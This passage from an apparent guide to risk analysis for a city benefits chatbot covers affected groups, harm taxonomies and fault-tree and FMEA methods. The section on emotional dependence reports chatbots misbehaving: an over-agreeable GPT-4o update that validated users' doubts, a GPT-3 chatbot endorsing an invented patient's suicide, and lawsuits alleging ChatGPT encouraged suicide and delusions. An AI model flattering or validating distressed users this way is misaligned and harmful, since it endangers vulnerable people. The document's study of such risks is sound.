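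As of 12 October 2026, the best model scored 76.93% on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a test of how well models help people with SNAP. This doesn't show that the model is better than the caseworkers, who scored 49%, because they took a different test. Gosciak and colleagues built their questions around the errors that government eligibility workers make, and asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. Caseworkers who could consult the rules, and who were answering the questions people usually ask, should do considerably better. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial with benefits adjudicators, similarly concludes that evaluation has to take place in context.

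The existing service's records are a better source. The invented city's clerks wrongly discourage 4 people in every 10,000 enquiries, and the provisional value for the assistant is 10. If every one of the 100,000 conversations replaced a phone call, residents would lose 100 claims a year with the assistant, compared with 40 with the clerks.

Not every conversation will replace a call, though. Suppose that 30,000 of them come from people who would otherwise have asked nobody, because they work during office hours or dread the phone. The clerks' errors then account for only 28 lost claims among the other 70,000. For the 30,000, the baseline is however many claims they would have lost by not asking. If the assistant rescues more than 72 of those, or about 1 in 400, fewer claims will be lost with it than without it. So the comparison may depend less on the assistant's accuracy than on how many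 new people it reaches, which nobody yet knows. (The residents it misleads are still worse off, whatever the total.)

The description must also state what will happen to the old service. If the assistant supplements the city's phone line, its users can still call for a second opinion. Shortening the line's hours to pay for the assistant would reduce that access, and would also reduce help for people who never use the assistant. The analysis must therefore treat any cut in hours as part of the deployment.

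### Listing the affected groups

Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, recommend starting from one concrete use and mapping the people, workflows and decisions around it. For the benefits assistant, an analyst can take a single answer and follow it outwards, asking at each stage who else it touches:

1. Who types the question? Users include people who ask on behalf of someone else.
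2. Whom does the answer describe, or help to decide about? A question about household income also concerns a partner, an adult child or a lodger.
3. Who never uses the system but lives with its effects?
4. Who operates it, corrects it or loses work to it?
5. Which wider communities feel the results, such as a neighbourhood where a wrong rule spreads by word of mouth?

People who never use the system are easy to forget because they don't appear in its logs. Piorkowski and colleagues ask about them explicitly, and a chatbot that New York City launched in 2023 to explain rules and regulations to business owners shows why. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that when reporters tested it in 2024, it suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers and that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. If landlords and employers using the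 chatbot had followed this advice, they would have harmed tenants and workers who never saw the conversation. The reporters showed that the answers were wrong, but not that anyone acted on them. The city took the chatbot down in February 2026.

Other people don't use a deployed system because they can't access it. GOV.UK Chat is available only in the phone app, and several readers of GDS's announcement asked about other ways to use it. One asked what was available for people without a smartphone. GDS replied that the website remains open to everyone and that it plans to explore a web version of the chat.

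For each group, the analyst records five things.

**Size** is the number of people in the group.

**Exposure** is worth recording as a share of the group as well as a count. Sixty clerks are a small group, but if they all work with the assistant every day, none of them can avoid its faults. The Council of Europe uses "level of exposure" slightly differently, to mean the share of a group that the system harms. Its example is people on low incomes, who could be highly exposed to a model that allocates benefits.

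**Vulnerability** is how badly a given error would hurt. A month without $600 is an annoyance to one household and an eviction for another.

**Ability to notice and correct an error** depends on what people already know. In May 2026, tax specialists at LITRG tried common tax questions on GOV.UK Chat, with mixed results (*New GOV.UK chatbot*). They could tell the good answers from the bad because they knew the rules, but most people who ask about a rule don't know it. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* warns that the confident tone of wrong answers makes errors harder to notice.

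**Access to redress** is whether someone who discovers the error can get it corrected. Raman and colleagues leave this out of their measurements of a model because it depends on the organisation that uses the model. The city can't buy redress from its provider and has to set it up itself.

The city's list might look like this, with every figure invented. The groups overlap, so their sizes don't add up to a total.

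| Group | Size | Exposure | Vulnerability | Ability to notice an error | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents who ask in English | 21,000 | 85,000 conversations a year | Mixed; many on low incomes | Low, unless they open the linked page | Complaint form, phone line |
| Residents who ask in other languages | 4,000 | 15,000 conversations a year | High; some fear for their visas | Very low; the linked page is in English | Complaint form, in English only |
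| Partners, children and lodgers of users | 30,000 | Whenever an answer affects the household's claim | High for children | None; they don't see the answer | Through the claimant |
| Eligible residents who never use it | 40,000, of whom 12,000 don't claim | Shorter phone hours; rules heard second-hand | High; many are old, ill or offline | Very low | Phone line and office, while they stay open |
| Landlords waiting for rent | 6,000 | When a tenant's claim fails | Low for most | Low | None |
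| Caseworkers and phone clerks | 60 | Every working day | Jobs; blame for the assistant's mistakes | High | Managers, union |
| Advice charities and migrant associations | 12 organisations | Clients who arrive with wrong answers | Small budgets | High; they see many cases | A contact at the benefits office |

The largest group in the table is the 40,000 people who will never open the chatbot. A satisfaction survey in the chat window, the cheapest way to collect feedback, would miss all of them. The table also shows a problem the city can fix before it measures anything, which is that a complaint form in English is of little use to the residents least able to spot an error.

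### Estimating group sizes before launch

Most of these sizes have to come from existing records, such as caseloads, call logs, visits to the benefits pages and the census. Each source misses some people. In the invented city, 9% of callers to the phone line ask for an interpreter, but people who speak little English may not call at all. The census shows that 18% of low-income households speak another language at home, though many of them would be happy to use English with a chatbot. The planned 15% is a provisional value between the two.

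To get from conversations to people, the city divides by the number of conversations per person:

users = conversations per year ÷ conversations per user per year

If each user has 4 conversations, 100,000 conversations come from 25,000 users, the number used in the first two rows of the table. The number would be 10,000 at 10 conversations each and 50,000 at 2 each. The city should keep the whole range in its analysis, because the number of users determines whether a repeated error keeps affecting the same few people or is spread across many.

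Usage in a trial can be a poor guide to usage after release. In one GOV.UK Chat test, 641 people with early access to the app asked 2,670 questions in four weeks, or 4.2 each. After the quiet release to all app users in March 2026, more than 7,800 people asked more than 15,000 questions in about seven weeks, or roughly 1.9 each. An estimate based on the testers would have been more than twice the actual number of questions per person. This may be partly because testers know that someone wants them to use the product, and partly because some public users had only just started using it when GDS published its count.

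Comparable services provide limited evidence, particularly about language. Rutgers' *Online Barriers to Food Assistance* reports that of 56 SNAP websites across the United States, only 11 had a chatbot, and 4 of those supported Spanish. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) found that some states' benefits chatbots perform inconsistently in Spanish and struggle with nuanced eligibility questions. This is a reason to expect the error rate in the invented city's 15,000 non-English conversations to differ from the rate in English, and to record the two rates as separate pending inputs.

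### Evidence that groups face and see different risks

A team could fill in the whole table without consulting the affected groups. Whether it should do so depends on how much the groups' own view of the risks would differ from the team's guess.

The human rights researchers Popken and Raman (2026), in *Building LLMs?*, describe interviews with 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about the use of language models in law, education and journalism. Interviewees in the Global South tended to use the models for more ambitious tasks and to speak well of them, while those in Europe, North America and Oceania were more cautious. Popken and Raman connect this difference to the state of existing institutions. Where institutions were already overstretched, models have begun to stand in for lawyers, teachers and journalists, which increases both the benefit and the possible harm. In Singapore's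 small claims tribunals, where no lawyers take part, a chatbot tells litigants how to file their documents. Litigants might not otherwise have had this free help, but they may have nobody to catch a mistake.

Access also differed. Some schools in Mexico have only one computer, so their pupils may never use a model and so miss any benefits it offers.

The interviews covered 56 people in 24 countries, which is a little over two per country and fewer than one per country in each of the three fields. That is far too few to establish how Mexico differs from Qatar. The interviewees were also mostly describing risks to other people, such as litigants, pupils and readers. The interviews do give good reason to think that the same model is used in very different situations, and that people who work in those situations can describe dangers that a developer elsewhere would not think of. But a city can't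 learn from them how large the differences will be among its own residents.

*Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) measures disagreement about AI risks between stakeholders simulated by language models, without surveying people. It covers hypothetical uses of AI in medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and fraud detection. GPT-4o named nine stakeholders for each use, such as surgeons, patients and family members. A risk assessment tool built on language models then picked the risks relevant to each stakeholder from a standard catalogue. The researchers reworded each description in several ways and kept a risk for a stakeholder only if it appeared for every wording, ignoring wordings that produced no risks. They counted a conflict whenever two stakeholders differed over whether something was a risk.

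| Use | Stakeholders | Risks | Conflicts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 | 66% |
| Self-driving vehicle | 9 | 25 | 14 | 56% |
| Medical diagnosis | 9 | 47 | 10 | 21% |

These rates look high partly because the definition counts a risk as a conflict even if only one stakeholder in nine dissents. Suppose that each of nine stakeholders marked risks at random, with a 10% chance of saying yes. The chance that they all agree on a risk is 0.9⁹ + 0.1⁹, or about 39%, so 61% of the risks would count as conflicts even though no stakeholder had a point of view. Low rates are also hard to interpret, because a risk that the strict filter removed for everybody counts as agreement. This may explain some of the 21% for medical diagnosis. Yadav and colleagues also dropped a ninth stakeholder in the fraud case because the tool found no risks for it. If they had kept it, it would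 have disagreed with every stakeholder for whom the tool found a risk.

The more serious limit is that a language model played every stakeholder. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that such stakeholders may miss the complexity of real situations, and Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones. The method can still be useful for drafting questions to put to real people. For example, if the simulated landlord and tenant disagree about something, the city can raise it at its first meeting with real ones.

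### Consulting the groups, and whether it is worth doing

The Council of Europe divides consultation into five steps. The team identifies the groups to consult, reflects on what its own background may prevent it from seeing, decides what it wants to learn, chooses a method that suits the people concerned, and carries out the consultation. The team should consider giving particular attention to people who are disproportionately at risk, especially vulnerable, or least able to influence the design.

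The usual research methods reach people who use the chatbot. In its web pilot of GOV.UK Chat, the government team ran 99 usability tests, asked 15 people to keep diaries for a week and analysed 576 surveys. This is a good way to learn how people use a chatbot, though it is much more than most cities could afford. To hear from people who will never open one, a city has to look elsewhere, at food banks, in GPs' waiting rooms or through the charities in the table.

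The invented city could hold four small rounds of paid interviews: 12 residents who claim benefits, 12 who speak little English (with interpreters), 10 eligible people who don't claim, and 8 caseworkers and clerks. Interviewers could show each resident a sample answer containing a mistake and ask what they would do next, which would be more useful than asking general questions about AI. The responses would provide the first observations for the column on noticing errors.

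A serious objection to this approach is that forty-two people can't represent a city, and those who agree to an interview are likely to be more confident and better connected than those who don't. The timing is often a bigger problem, because if the city has already signed the contract and announced a launch date, the interviews mainly allow it to say that it consulted. The Council of Europe's guidance does little to prevent this. It lets the team decide whether to consult at all, allows for limits on time and money, and gives the people consulted no power to stop a launch.

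Interviews with 12 residents are a poor way to measure how common a problem is, but they are much better at finding problems that nobody on the team had thought of. If none of the 12 notices the planted mistake, the true share who would notice could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence, and only if the 12 were a random sample, which they won't be). Among 12 people chosen at random, a problem that affects 1 person in 5 has a 93% chance of turning up at least once, while one that affects 1 in 50 has only a 22% chance. A dozen well-chosen interviews will therefore reveal many of a group's common problems but miss most of the rare ones. For this purpose, choosing people from different circumstances matters more than matching the census.

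The complaint about tokenism is harder to answer because it is often true. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that supposedly objective lists of AI risks result from human choices about what to name and measure, so whoever makes those choices also decides which harms get attention. Interviewing people does not change that if the same team then decides what to write down. The Council of Europe suggests publishing the findings and making a named person or unit responsible for following them up. The city could also list, before the first interview, which features of the deployment can still change, and if none can, it should skip the interviews to save everyone's time.

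Suppose the list includes the phone line's opening hours, and 7 of the 10 eligible people who don't claim say they would never discuss money with a chatbot but might phone someone. Ten people are too few to prove anything about 12,000, but their answers give the city a reason to keep those hours unchanged during the 12-month trial and to write that into the description, so that anyone who later wants to shorten the hours has to redo the analysis first.

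## Choosing the categories of harm

A harm taxonomy is a categorised list of the ways a technology can hurt people. Analysts use one as a checklist so that they don't focus on the first danger they think of and overlook others. Organisations that use the same list can also compare their analyses. Dozens of lists exist for AI, and the choice among them matters because people easily miss a harm that has no heading.

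### How the main lists divide up harm

Many later lists build on Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, held workshops and searched the literature, then sorted 21 risks into six areas:

- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
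- human-computer interaction, meaning harms that arise in conversation with a chatbot
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

"Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models" classifies a risk as "observed" if there was already evidence of it in language models and "anticipated" if there was not. The paper came out in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT.

The six areas are classified by several different principles. Discrimination is a kind of harm, malicious use is a cause, and human-computer interaction is a setting. Weidinger and colleagues focused on raw models and left out risks that depend on a particular application, except those of general-purpose chatbots. Because a deployer always has a particular application, the list can only be a starting point.

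For *The AI risk repository* (2024), a team at MIT tried to sort risks from other documents under Weidinger and colleagues' headings and changed the headings when a risk didn't fit. After one round with 100 extra risks, they reworded labels that made sense only for language models and added a subcategory for the welfare and rights of AI systems. They ended up with seven domains, including a new one called "AI system safety, failures and limitations". A separate scheme sorts the same risks by whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. The team keeps updating the database, which by the end of 2025 held about 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks, in 24 subdomains.

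Other researchers now use these headings as a common vocabulary. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated risks under the repository's names. They gave false or misleading information an average severity of 3.44 out of 5, close to the 3.49 for AI with dangerous capabilities. The ratings cover AI in general, so a city can't use them to decide which categories matter for its own chatbot.

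NIST's twelve generative AI risks also mix different kinds of category. Some are types of output, such as "confabulation" (confident false statements) and abusive sexual imagery, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) links to realistic deepfakes of real people. Others are kinds of damage, such as loss of privacy. "Value chain and component integration" concerns parts of the system from outside suppliers. NIST is now revising the parent framework, and the White House wants references to misinformation removed from it. A benefits office that copied its headings from a future version might therefore have no heading for misinformation, the one it needs most.

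Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) drew the categories in *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* from people's experience in one field, public health. They held focus groups and one interview with ten American public health professionals and ten members of the public about vaccines, opioid addiction or intimate partner violence. The discussions produced 11 types of risk in four groups: risks to individuals, to human-centred care, to the supply of information and to accountability for the technology.

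One sample question was whether a toxic partner can be nice for a long time. The model answered that toxic relationships can change if both partners commit to it, and recommended open communication. Participants were alarmed because the person asking might be living with an abuser, a risk that someone checking the answer only for factual errors might have missed.

The participants' worries also depended on the topic. Those discussing vaccines stressed misinformation, those discussing addiction feared advice that ignored a person's circumstances, and those discussing violence talked about safety and the loss of social support. Twenty people are too few to establish how common any of these harms is, but the differences between topics give a deployer reason to doubt that a general list of harms will emphasize the right ones.

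*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that taxonomies are too broad for assessing a single application. It proposes a card for each risk. The card names and describes the risk, gives evidence or a realistic scenario, places the risk in existing taxonomies, pairs each type of victim with a type of harm, states what has to happen for the harm to occur, and includes sample prompts and outputs. Other people can reuse the card for a different model.

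Suppose the benefits assistant wrongly tells a resident, in clumsy Spanish, that she doesn't qualify, and she gives up a claim worth $600. Each scheme has a category that fits this case, and several have more than one.

| Scheme | Sorted mainly by | Where the invented case could go |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Damage, cause and setting | Material harm from false information, or lower performance in some languages |
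| MIT repository, domains | Area of harm, plus faults in the system | Misinformation, unequal performance across groups, or lack of capability |
| MIT repository, causes | Who caused it, intent and timing | AI, unintentional, after deployment |
| NIST profile | Output, damage and system part | Confabulation, or harmful bias |
| Zhou and colleagues | Who or what suffers | A barrier to seeking help |
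| Risk cards | The victim paired with the harm | Resident, economic loss |

Because the headings overlap, the number of boxes ticked is a poor measure of how many risks an analyst has found. The schemes also have different uses. Sorting by damage helps find the people who could be hurt, sorting by cause helps choose precautions, and sorting by system part helps decide whether the city or its supplier should fix the problem.

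### Harm from failure and harm from success

Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish incompetence-based hazards, which arise when a system fails at something people want, from competence-based hazards, which arise when it succeeds at something they don't want. This distinction works with any of these lists.

The benefits assistant's wrong income limits are an example of the first kind. The second kind would occur if a violent man asked the assistant how a claimant can have payments sent to a different bank account, then used the answer to take his former partner's money. An accuracy test would not detect this harm because the assistant's answer was correct.

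Ordinary measures such as accuracy and robustness detect many failures. Wisakanto and colleagues consider competence-based hazards harder to predict, because nobody can list in advance every harmful thing a capable system might do well. They also expect these hazards to cause the larger harms. That expectation is about advanced AI in general and may not hold for the invented city's chatbot, which can only search 240 pages of rules. Plain mistakes will probably do most of the damage there. The city should still look for both kinds of hazard, since they call for different work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) pairs competence with tests of a model's capabilities, and incompetence with efforts to make it trustworthy.

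Harm can also come from a strong capability combined with a weak one. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a system that plans well but understands side effects poorly, so it competently carries out an unsafe plan. A chatbot has the same combination if it is very good at sounding sympathetic but bad at noticing that someone is losing touch with reality.

### What developers and researchers leave out

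The best evidence on gaps comes from *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), which compares the risks developers write about with the risks on researchers' lists and with harms that had already happened.

To learn developers' view of the risks, the researchers downloaded 461,181 model cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 64,116 cards (14%) had a section on risks, down from 17% in 2022. In 52,983 of these sections, the developer had not filled in the risk information the template requested, and 96% of all the sections were exact copies of others. Removing the copies left 2,672 cards. GPT-4o extracted 3,588 distinct risk mentions from these, and the researchers merged similar ones by hand into a catalogue of 2,863.

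Rao and colleagues took the researchers' view from the MIT repository, which then held 967 risks from 43 frameworks. For actual harms, they used the 869 incidents recorded as of January 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports about AI failures. They sorted the risks and incidents into the repository's seven domains, mostly using GPT-4o, which agreed with the repository's human labels 83% of the time.

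| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40% together with the next row | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | See above | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

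(The researchers' 40% is what remains after subtracting their other five shares.)

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical faults, and little about misuse, privacy or effects on society. Researchers wrote much more about effects on society, but misinformation's share of their writing was less than half its share of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups neglect malicious use and misinformation, which depend on how people behave. The evidence that developers neglect misuse is strong, since it made up 4% of their writing and 22% of incidents. The evidence is weaker for researchers, who gave misuse 17% of their writing.

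The incident column is a poor standard for judging a list of harms. Journalists report deepfake scams, but seldom a resident who failed to claim $600. Rao and colleagues point out that slow harms to society are hard to trace and rarely make the news, and they regard researchers' attention to these harms as foresight. The database also includes incidents involving all kinds of AI, such as a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray. A deployer can safely use the table to spot headings that its own suppliers are likely to leave blank, but it shouldn't read the percentages as likelihoods.

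The study also unintentionally shows how the choice of categories can change the results. Rao and colleagues sorted the developers' risks a second time, using a DeepMind taxonomy with no category for faults in the system itself. Some of the technical risks ended up under "representation and toxicity", whose share rose to more than 62%. Anyone reading only that version would have concluded that developers worry mainly about offensive and biased output.

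### Emotional dependence and reinforced delusions

Some people become attached to a chatbot in a way that damages the rest of their lives, and some develop or deepen false beliefs in long conversations with one. The early lists covered parts of both problems under several headings, but had no entry that would have led a deployer to check for them.

Weidinger and colleagues listed four risks under human-computer interaction and marked only one as observed: a chatbot with a female name or voice can reinforce stereotypes. They marked overreliance as "anticipated". They foresaw that users might credit a chatbot with empathy and trust it too much, leading to unsafe use, lost privacy and manipulation. They did not list loneliness or attachment. They came closest to delusions under misinformation, where they warned that a model could make someone more confident in an unfounded opinion and so increase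 polarisation. They also included under misinformation a case in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot built on GPT-3 whether an invented patient should kill themselves, and it replied "I think you should".

Stanford Law School's *Emotional Entanglement in Generative AI* (2024) examined "human-AI configuration" from NIST's 2024 draft profile. The profile, as reproduced in the Secure Controls Framework, lists "emotional entanglement" as one of three bracketed examples of "psychological impacts to humans".

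In an earlier version of Zhou and colleagues' study, *It's a conversation, not a quiz* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a participant who had lived with a violent partner recalled that the less she turned to real people, the easier it was to want to stay in the relationship. She thought a chatbot might make her feel heard but would not get her out of it.

The following two years brought much more evidence:

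- In March 2025, Fang, Liu and colleagues reported a four-week experiment with 981 people in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers had not assigned the amount of use at random, so lonely people may simply have used it more.
- In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable. The company said the model had validated users' doubts and reinforced negative emotions.
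- In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and drawn him away from his family. Seven more suits followed in California in November, alleging that the chatbot had driven users to suicide or into delusions. OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death.
- In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million and 560,000 people.
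- In January 2026, Character.AI, which runs a service for talking to fictional characters, and Google agreed to settle several families' suits. One came from the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died in 2024.

This evidence doesn't show how often chatbots cause such harm. The lawsuits contain allegations, the settlements are not court findings, and some of the people in OpenAI's count would have been ill anyway. But including a category of harm takes much less evidence than estimating its frequency. A plausible way for serious harm to occur is enough, and there was one by 2022, since a chatbot had already endorsed an invented patient's suicide. OpenAI didn't add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models until October 2025.

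A better list might not have prevented any of these cases, since listing a harm helps only if someone tests for it and acts on the result. But it would have given companies a reason to test long conversations with distressed users, which a set of single factual questions does not cover.

### A minimum set for a deployer

A deployer needs a list of harm categories short enough to use in a meeting. The list below groups harms by what people could lose, because a city can discuss that with residents before it knows anything about the model's faults.

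1. **Money, services and legal rights.** People consult most public chatbots in order to make a decision, and a false answer can cost them something they are entitled to.
2. **Physical safety and health.** Someone in danger may ask a question that looks routine, as in Zhou and colleagues' example of the toxic partner.
3. **Mental health and relationships.** This includes dependence and delusions, which need a place of their own because earlier lists scattered them.
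4. **Fair and respectful treatment.** Discrimination and toxic content make up 27% of recorded incidents, and an average error rate can hide poor service to a minority.
5. **Privacy.** It takes up only 3% of what developers write about risks, so a supplier's documents may say nothing useful.
6. **Human help and personal choice.** A chatbot can discourage people from seeking help elsewhere, and staff can stop using their own judgment. Developers almost never mention either.
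7. **Workers, institutions and the environment.** These harms build up slowly and rarely reach an incident database.
8. **Other.** This keeps Kaplan and Garrick's row for the scenarios nobody has thought of.

For each of the first seven categories, the analyst asks whether harm could come from the system getting something wrong, from the system working well, or from someone using it to hurt another person. The last two both involve a system that does its task competently, but misuse gets a separate question because developers often forget it. That makes 21 questions, which a small team can answer in a morning.

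In the table below, every entry is invented.

| Category | What it could look like for the benefits assistant | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Money, services and rights | A wrong income limit stops an eligible resident from applying | Keep |
| Safety and health | A resident mentions a partner's violence and gets only the rule on household income | Keep |
| Mental health and relationships | A resident who believes the benefits office is spying on them gets a reply that agrees | Keep |
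| Fair treatment | Answers are worse in the 15,000 conversations that aren't in English | Keep |
| Privacy | Passport numbers that residents type in remain in the logs | Keep |
| Human help and choice | Residents treat an answer as a decision and never speak to a caseworker | Keep |
| Workers, institutions and environment | Clerks take the blame for wrong answers; the system uses electricity | Keep the first, exclude electricity |
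| Other | Anything the first seven rows don't cover | Always keep |

The third row is worth keeping even though the average user contacts the service only four times a year. People write to a benefits office when they are ill, alone or about to lose their home, and keeping the row requires only one test conversation and a few minutes' thought from the city.

### Recording what the analysis leaves out

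A city that tries to study every category of harm in depth will probably study all of them badly. Excluding a category is acceptable if the city records the reason, the fact about the deployment that the reason relies on, the name of the person who decided, and what change would lead the city to reconsider.

There are three good reasons to exclude a category: the harm is impossible given what the system can do, it would add almost nothing to the baseline, or another row already covers it. Lack of evidence is not a good reason, because no category has evidence before launch.

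In this invented example, the head of the city's benefits office excludes the assistant's electricity use from the analysis and records why. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, the assistant's 260,000 answers a year would use about 62 kilowatt-hours. Even if each answer took ten times as much, the total would be roughly what an American home uses in three weeks. The head of the office will reopen the question if traffic grows a hundredfold or the city starts to train its own model.

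The city can also leave out chemical and biological weapons, which are on NIST's list. Its assistant runs on a commercial model that anyone can already use elsewhere, so deploying it adds very little danger. The city would need to reconsider if its version had weaker safeguards than the public one.

### Testing the list for completeness

The city can also use the MIT team's method to test its categories. It collects concrete harms from outside its own discussions and tries to place each one. As an illustration, a batch of 40 might include NIST's 12 risks, 8 incidents involving other public chatbots and 20 old complaints about the phone line. Any harm that ends up under "other" may need a new category. The city then checks that each group in its table of affected groups has at least one entry or a recorded reason for having none.

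A second test estimates how many specific harms are still missing. Two people write lists without consulting each other. Suppose that one finds 24 harms, the other finds 18, and 12 appear on both (invented figures). The second person has found half of the first person's harms. If that person found half of all the harms there are, the total is 36:

estimated total = 24 × 18 ÷ 12 = 36

The two people have found 30 harms between them, so about 6 are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate assumes that the two people search independently and that every harm is equally easy to find, and neither is likely. Two colleagues who have read the same reports will miss the same things, which makes the overlap between their lists too large and the estimate too low. Rao and colleagues' two groups had very different jobs, yet both gave misinformation less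 space than its share of incidents.

Passing these tests can't show that a list is complete, because the next harm might not fit, and one such harm is enough to prove that something is missing. Even if all 40 cases in the city's batch fit the list and were a random sample of possible harms, as many as 7% of possible harms could still fall outside it (at 95% confidence). The cases aren't a random sample, because they include only harms that somebody has already noticed and written down.

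A broad heading such as "harm to people, institutions or the environment" covers everything, as does the "other" row, but neither gives an analyst anything specific to look for. Specific entries are harder to write because they depend on what people will do with a system they haven't used yet. Wisakanto and colleagues consider it impossible to list all the ways AI could cause harm, and they tell assessors to add their own entries to the examples supplied. For the benefits assistant, the most useful additions will probably come from residents' conversations after launch, so someone at the city should review the "other" entries each month and decide whether any need their own heading.

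## Tracing how each harm would come about

A category such as "money, services and legal rights" describes what a city's residents could lose, but not how they would lose it. The analyst therefore turns each category into at least one risk pathway, made up of events that somebody could observe or prevent. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, say that a well-formed scenario must include the initial hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in between in causal order, the points where a safeguard could succeed or fail, and the final harm.

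"Residents get wrong information and lose money" names the harm but doesn't explain how it would come about. A usable version for the invented benefits assistant lists the steps: the income limit rises in January, the assistant still quotes the old one, a resident who now qualifies believes it, no caseworker notices, and the household goes without $600. Anyone at the benefits office who reads this can ask whose job it is to update the limit. Jackson and colleagues point out that building such a model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it clarifies assumptions and reveals gaps in the evidence.

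### Working forwards and backwards

An event tree starts from a single event and traces its possible consequences. It splits in two at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works, and every branch ends in an outcome. In this invented case, the starting event is that the income limit has risen but the assistant's page still gives last year's figure.

| Does someone correct the page before an affected resident asks? | Does a caseworker spot the wrong answer? | Does the resident ring the phone line anyway? | Outcome |
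|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | | | No harm |
| No | Yes | | The claim arrives a few days late |
| No | No | Yes | The claim arrives some weeks late |
| No | No | No | No claim; the household loses $600 |

Three yes-or-no questions could produce eight endings. This tree has four, because once one safeguard works the later ones no longer matter.

The tree also shows that the assistant's link to its source page, which the city might have counted on as a safeguard, wouldn't help. The page itself is out of date, so a careful resident who checks the answer there will see the same wrong limit.

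A fault tree runs the other way. The analyst starts with the harm and works back to its causes, joining them with AND where all of them must occur and with OR where any one is enough. Here is an invented tree for a privacy harm:

- **An outsider reads a resident's passport number.** This takes both of the following (AND):
  - The number is in the chat log, which again takes both (AND):
    - a resident types it
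    - the filter fails to remove it
  - The outsider gets hold of the log, which takes any one of these (OR):
    - a stolen staff password
    - a break-in at the provider
    - an email to the wrong address

Minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations of events that produce the harm. This tree has three, one for each way of getting the log, and all three include the resident typing the number and the filter missing it. A better filter would therefore close all three routes, while better passwords would close only one. Touzet and colleagues note that analysts often combine the two methods, using an event tree to trace what follows an event and fault trees to explain why each safeguard might fail. A "bow-tie" diagram shows both together, with causes to the left of a central event and consequences to the right.

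Trees suit systems whose parts an engineer can list. Wisakanto and colleagues write that a power grid divides into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but a neural network doesn't divide up that way and may behave differently after every update. A yes-or-no branch is also a crude way to describe a partly correct answer, such as one that gives the right income limit but is wrong about whose income counts.

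A city can avoid much of this by treating the model as one box that gives a right or wrong answer, and drawing the trees around it. Wisakanto and colleagues consider the steps where a system interacts with its immediate surroundings easier to interpret than the inside of the model or the later effects on society. A benefits office already understands some of the ways that pages, filters and passwords can fail.

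### Examining the parts and how they interact

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of a system's parts. For each part, the analyst records how it could fail, why, what effects the failure would have, how anyone would notice and what would prevent it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI by including causes outside the software, such as unclear rules about who handles a problem and people's tendency to trust automated output. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) describes fifteen ways these systems fail, including incorrect use of tools and "version drift", and an analyst can use them as entries in the analysis.

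Four invented rows for the benefits assistant:

| Part | Failure and cause | Effect | How the city would notice | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A page keeps last year's limit because nobody owns the update | Eligible residents hear that they don't qualify | Compare every page with the official rates each January | A named owner for each page |
| Tools | The search finds the wrong benefit because residents use its everyday name | A correct answer to a different question | The log records which page the search returned | State the benefit's full name in each reply |
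| Model | The provider's update makes replies sound more final | More residents treat an answer as a decision | Rerun 50 fixed questions after each update | Advance notice of updates, written into the contract |
| Human oversight | A caseworker trusts a wrong answer and approves it | The error stands | Plant known errors among the conversations | Show the rule before the assistant's answer |

FMEA's strength is that it makes someone think about every part, including routine ones such as who edits a web page. But it takes failures one at a time, while *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that a single cause can contribute to failures at several levels. The row for the model is also hard to fill in, because "gives a wrong answer" covers an unlimited number of mistakes, many of which depend on how a resident words the question. Because FMEA looks for failures, it also misses harm from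 correct answers, such as when a violent man learns how to redirect his former partner's payments.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) covers harms that occur even though nothing has broken. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes these hazards as arising among components that are each working "as designed". Suppose the assistant tells anyone who wants a decision to ring the phone line, and the phone line plays a message sending callers to the assistant to shorten its queue. Both do what the city set them up to do, but the resident never reaches a person.

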